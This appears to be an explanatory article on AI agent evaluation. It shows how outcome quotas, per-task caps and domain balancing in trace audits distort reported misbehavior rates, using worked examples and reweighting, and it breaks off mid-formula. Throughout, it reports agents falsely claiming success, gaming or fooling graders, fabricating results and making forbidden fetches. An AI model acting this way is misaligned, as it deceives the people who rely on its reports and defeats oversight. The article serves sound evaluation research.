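# How Trace Sampling Choices Distort Reported Rates of Agent Misbehavior

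## What an audit of agent traces counts

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading what they return. Companies and outside evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an automatic grader, and keep a record, or trace, of every attempt. An audit of agent traces is a search through those records for misbehavior, such as cheating on a task or claiming to have finished work that the agent never did. The result is usually a rate, the percentage of some unit that showed the behavior. Auditors seldom read every trace, and the percentage can change a lot depending on how they choose which traces to read and which unit they count.

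*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) is an audit with all the usual parts. Wang and colleagues gave agents 105 *tasks*, each a piece of software to repair or extend. In one task, a game counts two items when the player has picked up one, and the agent has to fix the count without breaking the rest of the game. The tasks fall into four *domains*: 36 concern websites, 29 games, 20 mobile apps and 20 DevOps (configuring and monitoring running services). A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and Wang and colleagues collected 2,040 of them. Some agents could work only with the code, while others could also see and operate the running program. The *trace* of a run is the stored record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. After each run, protected tests checked the repaired program and a further check looked for forbidden tool use. The resulting pass or fail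 is the *recorded outcome*.

A pass or fail leaves out how the agent went about its work. For that, reviewers read traces and noted, among other things, whether the agent had left parts of its repair unchecked. Whoever makes such a decision about a trace is the *judge*, which may be a person, as here, or another language model. Among agents with access to the screen, the reviewers found gaps in checking in 82 of the 84 failed runs they read, and also in 36 of the 41 successful ones, so a passing grade was no sign of careful work. They read 214 traces in all. The 2,040 runs behind those traces are the *pool*: the set from which an audit draws its sample and to which its rate is meant to apply. (Whether a benchmark's pool resembles anything outside the benchmark is a separate question.)

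### Why auditors read only part of the pool

Agent traces are long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran agents built on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 traces, many as long as a novel, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

Reading traces is slow and costs money. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on the findings of automatic judges, annotators needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service trace and 30 for a coding trace. At that pace, one person would need 680 to 1,020 hours to read Wang and colleagues' whole pool, and roughly 70 to 110 hours to read the 214 traces. Traces often need more than one reading. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that labeling for an earlier benchmark took about 115 person-minutes per trace, because four rounds of checking followed the first annotation. At a wage of 20 dollars an hour, that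 comes to 38 dollars a trace.

Language models can do much of the reading. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, used a model as judge to help give all 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 (honest engineering) to 1, instead of scoring only a sample. But models misread traces, so people have to check their work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covered 1,794 traces with more than 63,000 steps and called manual annotation alone "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, but two people still went through each complete trace. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that paying top models to read million-token traces several times can itself be too expensive. They argue that it still costs less than running more evaluations. That seems right, but samples are still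 needed, since they also want people to validate the model's labels on a subset.

The behavior may also be very rare. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific code, was supposed to block its agents' network access. A later inspection of 5,314 runs found 21 confirmed cases in which an agent had fetched forbidden material anyway. If each case came from a different run, a random sample of 200 runs would contain 0.8 of them on average and would have a 45% chance of containing none. An auditor who wants to see what such a run looks like therefore has good reason to search for one instead of sampling at random.

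### Random and strategic selection

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise researchers on which traces to read. They work at AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organization METR and several other institutions. Because nobody can read every trace in a large set, they say researchers can sample, and that sampling "can be random or strategic". Nearly all their detailed advice is about strategic sampling. They suggest choosing traces of different lengths, from each score category, from tasks where repeated attempts scored very differently, and from runs that barely passed or barely failed. They also suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. They recommend oversampling rare but important categories. For example, if mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's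 conversations, they should make up more than 5% of the conversations the researcher reads.

This advice is sensible for the use Dubois and colleagues have in mind. Early in their pipeline, researchers read traces to learn what the behavior looks like. An automatic scanner then goes over the whole database, and people validate it on a set of runs that spans outcomes, confidence levels and scanner categories and includes some runs the scanner did not flag. A lopsided selection does no harm at the reading stage, because the count comes from the scanner. Dubois and colleagues also warn that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence, and they ask researchers to report population-level statistics. But their list of statistical practices doesn't explain how to get such a statistic when the strategically chosen traces are the only ones anybody judged, as is the case in many audits.

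Some audits don't need a rate. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the worry is an agent that deletes databases, a small number of identified incidents may be enough, and the goal is to avoid missing one. A biased search is appropriate for that purpose, but dividing the number of incidents it finds by the number of traces read gives a misleading rate.

Three selection rules recur in published audits. An *outcome quota* fixes how many traces come from successful runs and how many from failed ones. Wang and colleagues took up to two failures and one success for every combination of model, domain and type of access. In the general-task part of its benchmark, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) took 20 runs with full credit and 60 without from each pairing of a model with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The quota provides enough successes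 and failures to compare, even when an agent nearly always fails.

A *per-task cap* limits how many traces any one task may contribute. Runs of the same task tend to resemble one another, so a reader learns more from a trace of a new task than from another trace of a task already read. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. The researchers looked for failed runs on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded. They found 84, all from 21 tasks, and a cap of three per task left 58.

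*Domain balancing* means taking the same number of traces from every domain. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings of agent failure, reviewed 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks, although the number available ranged from 365 to 2,318. A proportional sample of the same total size would have included only about 46 runs from the benchmark with the fewest failures, which isn't much to base a description on.

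All of these rules can give some runs a better chance of selection than others. A run's *inclusion probability* is its chance of entering the sample under a given rule. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 20 attempts at DevOps tasks with access to the screen, of which 16 succeeded and 4 failed. The quota was two failures and one success, selected using a scrambled but fixed ordering of the tasks. If that ordering is effectively random, each failure had an inclusion probability of 1/2 and each success had one of 1/16, so a given failure was eight times as likely to be reviewed as a given success.

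When every run is equally likely to be sampled, as in a simple random sample, the percentage of sampled runs with misbehavior estimates the percentage in the whole pool. Unequal sampling probabilities generally bias the raw percentage, but an auditor who knows the probabilities can correct for this by weighting the traces.

Some researchers warn that percentages from their own samples do not estimate prevalence. Yao and colleagues kept the inclusion probabilities and note that their percentages are "not weighted population prevalence". *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in agents' working process, has one sample balanced by model and another by risk level, and warns that neither estimates prevalence. *TRACER* (2026), which deals with failures in dialogue, balanced its annotated set to cover all four categories of failure and cautions readers not to mistake it for the true distribution.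 These warnings are easily lost when the percentages are quoted elsewhere.

### Four rates from one pool

A pool of agent traces has at least four true rates of misbehavior, and even an auditor who read every trace and made no mistakes would have to choose between them. This complicates any discussion of sampling error, because the error depends on which rate the sample is meant to estimate.

Let the pool contain $N$ runs across $T$ tasks and $D$ domains, and let $M$ of those runs show the misbehavior. Task $t$ has $N_t$ runs, of which $M_t$ show the misbehavior, and domain $d$ has $N_d$ runs, of which $M_d$ show it. Of the $N_F$ runs that failed, $M_F$ show the misbehavior.

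- The per-run rate, also called prevalence, is $M/N$.
- The per-task rate is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t M_t/N_t$, the average of the tasks' own rates.
- The per-failure rate is $M_F/N_F$.
- The domain-averaged rate is $\frac{1}{D}\sum_d M_d/N_d$, the average of the domains' own per-run rates.

A hypothetical pool of 100 runs shows how much these can differ. In this example, the agent misbehaves when it falsely claims to have tested its work.

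| Task | Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Misbehaving runs | Misbehaving runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coding | 60 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| B | coding | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | coding | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| D | web | 20 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| All | | 100 | 40 | 17 | 16 |

The per-run rate is 17/100, or 17%. The four tasks have rates of 5%, 10%, 40% and 45%, so the per-task rate is 25%. The per-failure rate is 16/40, or 40%. Coding has 8 misbehaving runs in 80 (10%) and web has 9 in 20 (45%), so the domain-averaged rate is 27.5%.

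All four rates are valid. The per-run rate is the chance that a run picked at random from the pool shows the behavior. Task A dominates this rate because it has most of the runs. The per-task rate is the chance of seeing the behavior after picking a task at random and then one of its runs. That makes more sense if task A has 60 runs only because an engineer happened to restart it a lot. The domain-averaged rate gives coding and web work equal weight, however much of each the pool contains. The per-failure rate is narrower, measuring how often the behavior appears when the agent fails and ignoring the 60 successful runs.

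The per-run and per-task rates agree when every task has the same number of runs. They nearly agree in Wang and colleagues' pool, where each mobile task has 17 runs and every other task has 20. In many pools, the number of runs varies more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating and cautioned that the number of runs could differ by task and by model because staff had gathered the data for other purposes.

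*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of agents that do damage in office software, shows how uneven run counts across tasks can affect a reported rate. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 224 runs, a per-run rate of 2.2%. All five came from one of the 20 tasks, which had 32 runs, while the other 19 averaged about ten each. That task's rate was 5/32, or 15.6%, and averaging it with nineteen zeros gives a per-task rate of 0.8%. The per-run rate is almost three times the per-task rate, even though both use all 224 runs.

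Published rates come in several of these forms. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* has a per-run rate for each model: the percentage of its traces in cyber evaluations that contain an attempt to cheat, as found by a language model acting as judge. (AISI treats these as lower bounds, because the judge may miss cases.) Kirgis and colleagues recommend computing prevalence by outcome first, which means a per-failure rate and a matching rate for successes. They have a good reason: if nearly all the cheating happens in runs that fail anyway, it has done little to inflate the benchmark score. The two rates combine into the per-run rate as

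$$\frac{M}{N} = f\,r_F + (1-f)\,r_S,$$

where $f$ is the share of the pool's runs that failed, $r_F$ is the per-failure rate and $r_S$ is the rate among successful runs. In the invented pool, this is 0.4 × 40% plus 0.6 × 1.7%, which gives 17% again. An auditor who has only $r_F$ is missing two numbers.

### False success on tau2-bench

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a real case where both missing numbers are available. The runs come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in airline, retail and telecom. Its grader checks whether the final state of the environment matches what the task called for. Advani studies *false success*, in which the agent tells the customer that the job is done but the grader finds that it isn't. An agent might tell a customer that it has issued a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

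The pool consists of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, of which 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by applying two sets of text patterns to each agent's closing message. One set matches claims of completion ("successfully", "has been processed") and the other matches admissions and handovers ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human agent"). This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases in which both sets matched or neither did. A human check of 200 labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. The check used its own quota of 100 labeled false successes and 100 labeled honest failures, so its even split does not indicate how common false success is.

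Agents falsely claimed success in 616 of the 1,730 runs that failed, or 35.6%. Someone who skims the paper could easily take this per-failure rate to mean that agents make false claims of success in more than a third of all runs. The per-run rate is 616/9,876, or 6.2%, because only 17.5% of runs failed and a claim of success is true by definition when the run succeeded.

If all 361 ambiguous cases were false successes, the per-failure rate would rise to 56.5% and the per-run rate to 9.9%, even if every other label were correct.

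False success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state of things independently. Telecom runs also failed about half as often. False success therefore occurred in roughly 10% of runs in both airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom, for an average of about 6.9% across domains. Calculating a per-task rate would require data from the individual runs, because totals by domain don't show how the false successes were spread over tasks.

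Advani reports that false success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Ranking the models by how often a customer would hear a false claim of success also requires each model's failure rate, because a model that rarely fails has few occasions to make such a claim.

The rate of this particular misbehavior in successful runs is zero, but most other kinds can occur in runs that pass. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, involved violations of procedure such as skipping a required policy check. In *ScienceIDE*, 13 of the 21 confirmed forbidden fetches were in runs that the grader had scored as solved. An auditor who read only failures would have missed those 13 and could not have calculated the per-run rate from the failure share alone.

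Even a rate "per failure" can depend on which runs the denominator includes. Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks in which agents can file a formal report of success or failure when they finish. The false success rate there was 75.8%, or 1,425 of 1,879. That denominator excludes two of the four agent designs, which never reported failure, and every run that stopped without a report. Across all 3,510 runs of the other two designs, the false success rate was 40.6%.

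## Quotas on successes, failures and task success rates

The per-run misbehavior rate is an average of the rates among failed and successful runs, weighted by how common each is in the pool. An auditor who decides in advance how many failures and successes to read changes those weights. The share of misbehaving traces in the sample will then usually differ from the pool's rate, and reading more traces under the same quota won't correct this.

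### The error of an unweighted rate

Suppose an auditor assigns every run in the pool to exactly one group and samples each group separately. Survey statisticians call these groups *strata*. The strata might be failed and successful runs, or bands of scores. Stratum $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the pool's runs, and a share $r_h$ of its runs show the misbehavior. The true per-run rate is then $\sum_h W_h r_h$.

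The quotas give stratum $h$ a share $w_h$ of the sample. Assume that the auditor draws at random within each stratum and that the judge makes no mistakes. On average, the traces from stratum $h$ show the misbehavior at the rate $r_h$, so the percentage for the whole sample averages $\sum_h w_h r_h$. Subtracting the true rate gives

$$\text{error} = \sum_h (w_h - W_h)\, r_h.$$

Any one sample can land above or below its average by chance. The formula gives the part of the error that does not depend on sample size, because doubling every quota leaves every $w_h$ unchanged.

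With only failures and successes, the formula gets simpler. Let $f$ be the share of the pool's runs that failed, as before, and let $q$ be the share of the sampled runs that failed. Then

$$\text{error} = (q - f)(r_F - r_S),$$

where $r_F$ and $r_S$ are the rates among failures and successes. The error is zero if the sample has the same proportion of failures as the pool ($q = f$), or if the misbehavior is equally common in failures and successes ($r_F = r_S$). With three or more strata, positive and negative terms can also cancel by accident. An auditor shouldn't count on this, since terms that cancel for one behavior generally won't cancel for another behavior in the same sample.

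The second factor explains why some quota samples do little harm. Reviewers in the *CUA-SWE* audit found gaps in checking in 97.6% of the failed runs they read and 87.8% of the successful ones, or 94.4% overall. If those traces are typical of the pool's failures and successes, the per-run rate lies between 87.8% and 97.6%, whatever the pool's failure share. The raw 94.4% is therefore at most 6.6 points too high or 3.2 points too low. The rates of most other kinds of misbehavior differ much more between failed and successful runs.

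### Two behaviors under one quota

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 runs, 800 succeeded and 200 failed. An auditor reads 100 of each, so $q$ is 50% and $f$ is 20%.

The auditor is looking for two behaviors. One is a false claim of success, such as reporting that every test passed when the agent never ran some of them. (This is broader than Advani's false success, which can only occur in a failed run.) Suppose false claims occur in 1% of successes and 21% of failures. The other is gaming the tests, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Gaming often makes the agent pass, so suppose it occurs in 6% of successes and 1% of failures.

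| | False claims | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 800 successes | 8 | 48 |
| Cases among 200 failures | 42 | 2 |
| True per-run rate | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cases in 100 sampled successes | 1 | 6 |
| Expected cases in 100 sampled failures | 21 | 1 |
| Unweighted rate in the sample | 11% | 3.5% |

The quota raises the rate of false claims by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points and lowers the rate of test gaming by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Both behaviors are equally common in the pool, but the sample percentages make false claims look three times as common as test gaming.

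A reader who knows the quota and the pool's failure share can put limits on this distortion without knowing whether the misbehavior occurred in failures or successes. Failures make up 50% of the sample and 20% of the pool, a ratio of 2.5, while successes make up 50% of the sample and 80% of the pool, a ratio of 0.625. The unweighted rate of any behavior must therefore be, on average, between 0.625 and 2.5 times its true rate. Ignoring sampling error, a reported rate of 11% means the true rate is between 4.4% and 17.6%.

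The false successes that Advani counted on tau2-bench occurred in 6.2% of runs, but in a sample with equal numbers of failures and successes, they would make up 17.8% of traces on average.

Oversampling failures will understate gaming if gaming is concentrated in successful runs, but *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check whether it is. The paper examined five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that gives partial credit. It counted a run as gamed if the agent had reached correct values without doing the work, usually by making them up or copying them. Claude Opus 5 gamed 10 of 97 runs, but only 1 of the 22 that the benchmark recorded as passes. GPT-5.6 Sol gamed 49 of 97 runs and 10 of its 21 passes.

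Gaming was slightly more common outside the passes for both models, at 12% against 5% for Opus and 51% against 48% for Sol, perhaps because an agent can make up one correct value and still get the rest of the task wrong. A sample with equal numbers of passes and other runs would show a gaming rate of 8.3% for Opus instead of 10.3%, and 49.5% for Sol instead of 50.5%. With about twenty passes per model, the differences between passes and other runs could easily be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that gaming is concentrated in passes. Sediqin and colleagues found false claims of completion in every score band for every model, including full passes.

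A quota does no harm if the auditor only wants to compare successes with failures. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) used 16 resolved and 16 unresolved coding tasks to check whether a contrast between two traces would recur in a larger sample. Equal numbers suit that purpose, and if traces are drawn at random within each group, each group's percentage is unbiased. Pooling the groups into one percentage can distort it. Weights can correct this distortion. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), for example, used them to undo quotas that had over-represented rare categories.

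### Agents that succeed at different rates

An auditor comparing several agents will often give each the same quota, which looks fair. Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of its runs and agent B in 50%, and both misbehave in 20% of their failures and never in their successes. Agent A then misbehaves in 10% × 20% = 2% of its runs, and agent B in 50% × 20% = 10%.

If the auditor reads equal numbers of failures and successes from each agent, both will show a rate of 10%. This is correct for B, which fails half the time, but five times too high for A. The quota removes the difference between the agents' rates, which came entirely from how often each agent fails.

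The quota can even reverse the ranking. Suppose agent C succeeds in 95% of its runs and misbehaves in 40% of its failures. Its per-run rate is 2%, a fifth of B's, but in the quota sample C's rate is 20% and B's is 10%.

The same thing can happen with two versions of one agent. If an update raises the success rate from 50% to 90% and leaves behavior in failures unchanged, users will encounter the misbehavior a fifth as often. Audits with equal quotas before and after the update would show no change.

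The quota figures show only how the agents would compare if they all failed half the time. Demographers make a similar adjustment when they compare two countries' death rates as though both had the same age distribution. But someone choosing an agent will be exposed to its actual failure rate.

In tau2-bench, runs failed 22% of the time in airline tasks and 11% in telecom. If an auditor took equal numbers of failures and successes within each domain, the rate of false success would rise from about 10% to more than 22% in airline, a factor of 2.3, and from 0.4% to 1.7% in telecom, a factor of 4.6. The less often an agent fails, the more this quota inflates the reported rate of misbehavior that occurs in its failures.

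Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times with each agent to see whether the score stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Because the agents had started with different mixes of passes and failures, the researchers caution that their instability rates "are comparable only within band". An auditor can treat misbehavior the same way by comparing agents' failed runs and successful runs separately, then weighting the two rates by each agent's own share of failures and successes to get its per-run rate.

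### Misbehavior that changes the recorded outcome

The discussion so far has treated each run's outcome as fixed, with misbehavior more common among either successes or failures. Gaming is harder to handle because it can turn a failure into a recorded success.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts. It solves 700 tasks honestly and can't solve the other 300. On 60 of those 300 it tries to game the grader, so the per-run rate of gaming is 6%. What an outcome quota shows depends on how many of the 60 attempts fool the grader:

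| Attempts that fool the grader | Gamed runs among recorded successes | Gamed runs among recorded failures | True per-run rate | Rate with a 50/50 quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 700 (0%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 6% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 of 750 (6.7%) | 10 of 250 (4%) | 6% | 5.3% |
| All 60 | 60 of 760 (7.9%) | 0 of 240 (0%) | 6% | 3.9% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. If the benchmark's maintainers repaired a grader that the agent could always fool, the quota figure would rise from 3.9% to 10%, and they might conclude that the repair had caused more gaming.

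The error formula still holds here, and weighting still recovers the 6%, because both depend only on how the auditor drew the sample, which was by recorded outcome. This is true even when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders on saved output and found that between 2 and 9 recorded passes per model became failures. An auditor who had set quotas on the recorded outcomes would still need to weight by the recorded counts, even after learning of such mistakes.

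The separate rates for failures and successes are harder to interpret. In the middle row of the table, the agent tried to cheat on 20% of the tasks it couldn't solve, but it gamed only 4% of its recorded failures because most of those attempts were recorded as successes. The 4% could suggest that the agent rarely cheats when it is stuck. Recovering the 20% would require knowing which gamed successes would otherwise have failed, and an ordinary trace doesn't show that.

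Recording whether the gaming could have worked is a partial remedy. The rubric in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, separates gaming that was *present* from gaming that was *effective*, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the automatic reward. If an agent weakens a hidden test, the gaming is present but not effective, because the grading software overwrites the edited file. Only effective gaming can move a run from the failures to the successes. However, some runs with effective gaming may have passed without it, because the rubric requires only that the gaming could plausibly have changed the reward.

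Models are difficult to compare when an audit covers only passes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) judged passing traces from several models and counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it involved confirmed reward hacking. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73.5%), and its successor Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36 (11.1%).

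But the newer model passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues explain that a model that stops exploiting a task fails it, which removes the task from the denominator. Fable 5 had violations on 24 (66.7%) of the 36 tasks that both models passed, so selection accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point drop. The rest is a difference on the same tasks. Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment, because the models may have had different access to the network and to the code's history.

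Removing gamed runs doesn't measure ability accurately either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which uses games where a program can detect hacks, defines a *hack-free win rate* as the chance of winning given that the agent didn't hack. For the bottom row of the table, this kind of calculation gives 700 honest successes out of 940 honest attempts, or 74.5%. This is too high because the 60 discarded runs all came from tasks the agent couldn't solve. Counting those runs as failures gives 70%, the share of tasks the agent solved honestly.

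### Selecting tasks by success rate

Auditors can also select whole tasks by how often an agent succeeds at them. For example, Dubois and colleagues advise reading tasks where repeated attempts scored very differently. The resulting sample can look as if it came from an outcome quota, but the correction for such a quota won't fix it.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* has the clearest example. The researchers took failed runs only from tasks that their agent, built on Qwen3.6-27B, had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Only 21 of the 150 coding tasks met this criterion.

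| Successes out of 8 | Tasks | Runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 224 | 224 |
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 56 |
| 2 to 6 | 21 | 168 | 84 |
| 7 | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| 8 | 77 | 616 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 1,200 | 380 |

The band was a sensible choice for finding where in a failed run the agent lost its chance of success. The researchers restarted the agent from intermediate points and counted how often it recovered. This reveals little if the agent never solves the task, because it has no chance of success to lose, or if it almost always solves the task, because most restarts will succeed unless they begin late in the failed run. The researchers don't use the band to estimate a rate of misbehavior.

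The band happens to contain 84 failures and 84 successes, the same mix that a 50/50 outcome quota would produce. An auditor could weight these runs to match the pool's 32% failure rate, but the band's failures still wouldn't represent the pool's failures. Only 22% of the pool's failed runs are in the band, while 59% come from the 28 tasks that the agent never solved.

Those failures may well involve different behavior. Suppose the agent fakes a result in 40% of its failures on tasks it never solves and in 10% of its other failures. The true per-failure rate is 27.7%, but sampling only from the band would give 10%. An outcome quota with random draws doesn't cause this problem, because every failed run has the same chance of selection. With the band, runs outside it have no chance of selection, so weighting the sampled traces can't correct for their absence.

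Eight attempts also give only a rough idea of how hard a task is. A task that the agent solves 90% of the time has a 19% chance of producing six or fewer successes, which would put it in the band by chance. Which tasks fall in the band also depends on the agent. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, 44 tasks fell in the band, 65 were never solved and 14 were always solved. An auditor who compared the two agents within their own bands would be using different sets of tasks.

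### Reweighting Harness-Bench

Yao and colleagues used an outcome quota in *Harness-Bench* and documented it unusually well. The main part of the benchmark has 274 general tasks, which they ran once with each of the 70 pairings of ten models and seven harnesses. This gave 19,180 runs, each with a score from 0 to 1.

Their quota for each pairing was 20 full-credit runs and 60 others. They first divided the 60 places equally among three score bands: zero, above zero but below 0.80, and at least 0.80 without full credit. If a band had too few runs, its unused places went to the band with the most runs left. Within each band, every type of task got at least two places when enough runs were available.

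The resulting sample has 5,600 runs. Yao and colleagues picked other runs as matched comparisons or to fill gaps in coverage, and left these out of the percentages.

Although they kept every run's inclusion probability, their chart of error types plots unweighted percentages. They say so in the caption and warn against reading such figures as prevalence. They published no weighted rates, so the reweighted figures below are new calculations from their counts.

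The most common problem was a *verification error*, in which an agent's check or claim of completion conflicts with visible evidence or omits an explicit requirement. It appeared in 948 of the 5,600 sampled runs, or 16.9%. Only 24 of these were among the 1,400 full-credit runs (1.7%), and the other 924 were among the 4,200 runs without full credit (22.0%). In the pool, 26.2% of runs received full credit. The reweighted rate is therefore

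$$0.262 \times 1.7\% + 0.738 \times 22.0\% \approx 16.7\%.$$

The correction is only about a quarter of a percentage point, even though verification errors were thirteen times as common in runs without full credit, because the quota of 25% full-credit runs almost matched their share of the pool. If 80% of the pool had received full credit, the same error rates within the two groups would give a per-run rate of 5.8%, but the chart would still show 16.9%.

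The ranking of error types could also change. Tool-calling errors appeared in 14.1% of full-credit runs and 11.8% of other runs, perhaps because agents usually recovered from them. Their reweighted rate is 12.4%, the same as in the sample. In a pool with 80% full-credit runs, the rate would be 13.6%, and tool-calling errors would be more common than verification errors.

The multimodal part of the benchmark, whose tasks involve material such as images, needed a larger correction. Of its 1,274 runs, 16.9% received full credit, compared with 22.4% of the 588 sampled runs. Reweighting raises the rate of verification errors from 36.9% to 39.4%.

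Comparisons between pairings are less reliable than the overall figure because the pairings had the same quota but different success rates. GLM-5.3 with the OpenCode harness received full credit in 36% of its general-task runs, and Qwen3.8-27B with the Nanobot harness in 17%. Their unweighted rates of verification error were 25.0% and 18.8%. If all of these errors were in runs without full credit, as nearly all were in the whole sample, reweighting gives 21.4% and 20.7%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the quota.

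The published tables don't allow a complete correction. They give error counts for full-credit runs and for all sampled runs, but don't divide the remaining errors among the three lower bands. The 16.7% figure therefore depends on the 60 lower-scoring runs per pairing being representative of all runs without full credit.

Runs that scored at least 0.80 without full credit make up 24.6% of the pool and 24.9% of the sample. Runs below 0.80 make up 49.2% of the pool and 50.1% of the sample, but the pool's split between zero scores and partial credit within this group remains unchecked. Zero scores make up 23.6% of the sample. They make up at least 7% of the pool, because the sample alone contains 1,321 of them. Their share of the pool can't be much above 31%, or the average score would be lower than the agents' actual average of 65%.

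Within that range, the error could be larger than the quarter-point correction. For example, if zero-score runs were over-represented by 10 percentage points at the expense of runs with some credit, and the two bands' rates of verification error differed by 20 points, the overall rate would be off by 2 points. The inclusion probabilities that Yao and colleagues kept would make it possible to calculate the error and to adjust for the minimum number of places they gave each type of task.

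## Caps on the number of traces per task

A cap on traces per task changes the mix of tasks in a sample by keeping a few tasks or projects from dominating it. It also spares auditors near-identical traces. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used 100 recorded coding sessions as openings for simulated conversations with agents. A random sample of 100 from the pool of 716 sessions would have included about 31 from a single code repository. Lim and Neo instead took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository, and the final sample covered 41 repositories. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which turns recorded sessions into tests for coding agents, has a limit of eight per repository, also for variety.

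A cap also limits the cost of labeling traces. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) gathered 345,667 traces to look for stable differences between models, and they wanted a language model to label every step. After filtering out unsuitable traces, they kept at most 30 for each combination of model, kind of task and harness. That still left 27,803 traces with 947,383 steps to label.

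None of these projects needed to know the rate of misbehavior in its original pool. For an auditor who does, a cap on traces per task can change the estimated rate by a factor of ten.

### The rate under a cap

As before, task $t$ has $N_t$ runs, of which $M_t$ show the misbehavior. Let $p_t = M_t/N_t$ be the task's own rate. With a cap of $k$, the auditor reads all the runs of a task that has $k$ or fewer, and $k$ runs of any larger task. If the auditor picks those runs at random and the judge makes no mistakes, the unweighted percentage in the sample averages

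$$\frac{\sum_t \min(N_t, k)\, p_t}{\sum_t \min(N_t, k)}.$$

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 runs, one task has 600 runs, and 180 of them (30%) show the misbehavior. The other 40 tasks have 10 runs each, and 4 of those 400 runs show it, for an average rate of 1%. The per-run rate is 184/1,000, or 18.4%. The per-task rate is (30% + 40 × 1%)/41, or 1.7%.

With a cap of 5, the auditor reads 5 runs of the large task and 200 runs across the other tasks. The expected number of cases is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 in 205 traces, or 1.7%, which equals the per-task rate. Each run of the large task had a 1 in 120 chance of entering the sample, and every other run had a 1 in 2 chance.

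| Cap | Traces read | Share from the large task | Expected cases | Unweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 2% | 3.5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 410 | 2% | 7 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 450 | 11% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 500 | 20% | 34 | 6.8% |
| 300 | 700 | 43% | 94 | 13.4% |
| None | 1,000 | 60% | 184 | 18.4% |

If every task has at least $k$ runs, every task contributes exactly $k$ traces. The $k$ cancels out of the formula and leaves the plain average of the tasks' rates. An auditor who wanted the per-run rate has estimated the per-task rate instead.

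With a higher cap of $k$, tasks with more than $k$ runs all count equally, while smaller tasks count in proportion to their runs. The 6.8% in the table is the per-run rate this pool would have had if someone had stopped the large task after 100 typical runs. It differs from both the pool's actual per-run rate and its per-task rate. Two auditors who chose caps of 10 and 100 would report rates that differ by a factor of four for the same runs.

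The capped rates in this example all lie between the per-task and per-run rates, but a capped rate can also fall outside that range, so it can't be relied on as a compromise between the two. If three tasks have 10, 100 and 1,000 runs, and the agent misbehaves only in the task with 100 runs, in 30% of them, the per-run rate is 2.7% and the per-task rate is 10%. A cap of 100 runs per task gives 14.3%.

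A cap has little effect when most tasks have similar numbers of runs. *SWE-Marathon* analyzes 526 failed runs on ten tasks and reports that 81 of the runs (15.4%) involved gaming the tests. Nine of the tasks had between 50 and 70 failures each, and the tenth had 6. Averaging the ten tasks' rates gives 13.4%, and a cap of 20 failed runs per task would have given 14.4%.

### When run counts and misbehavior are related

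The gap between the per-run and per-task rates is

$$\frac{M}{N} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N_t, p_t)}{\bar N},$$

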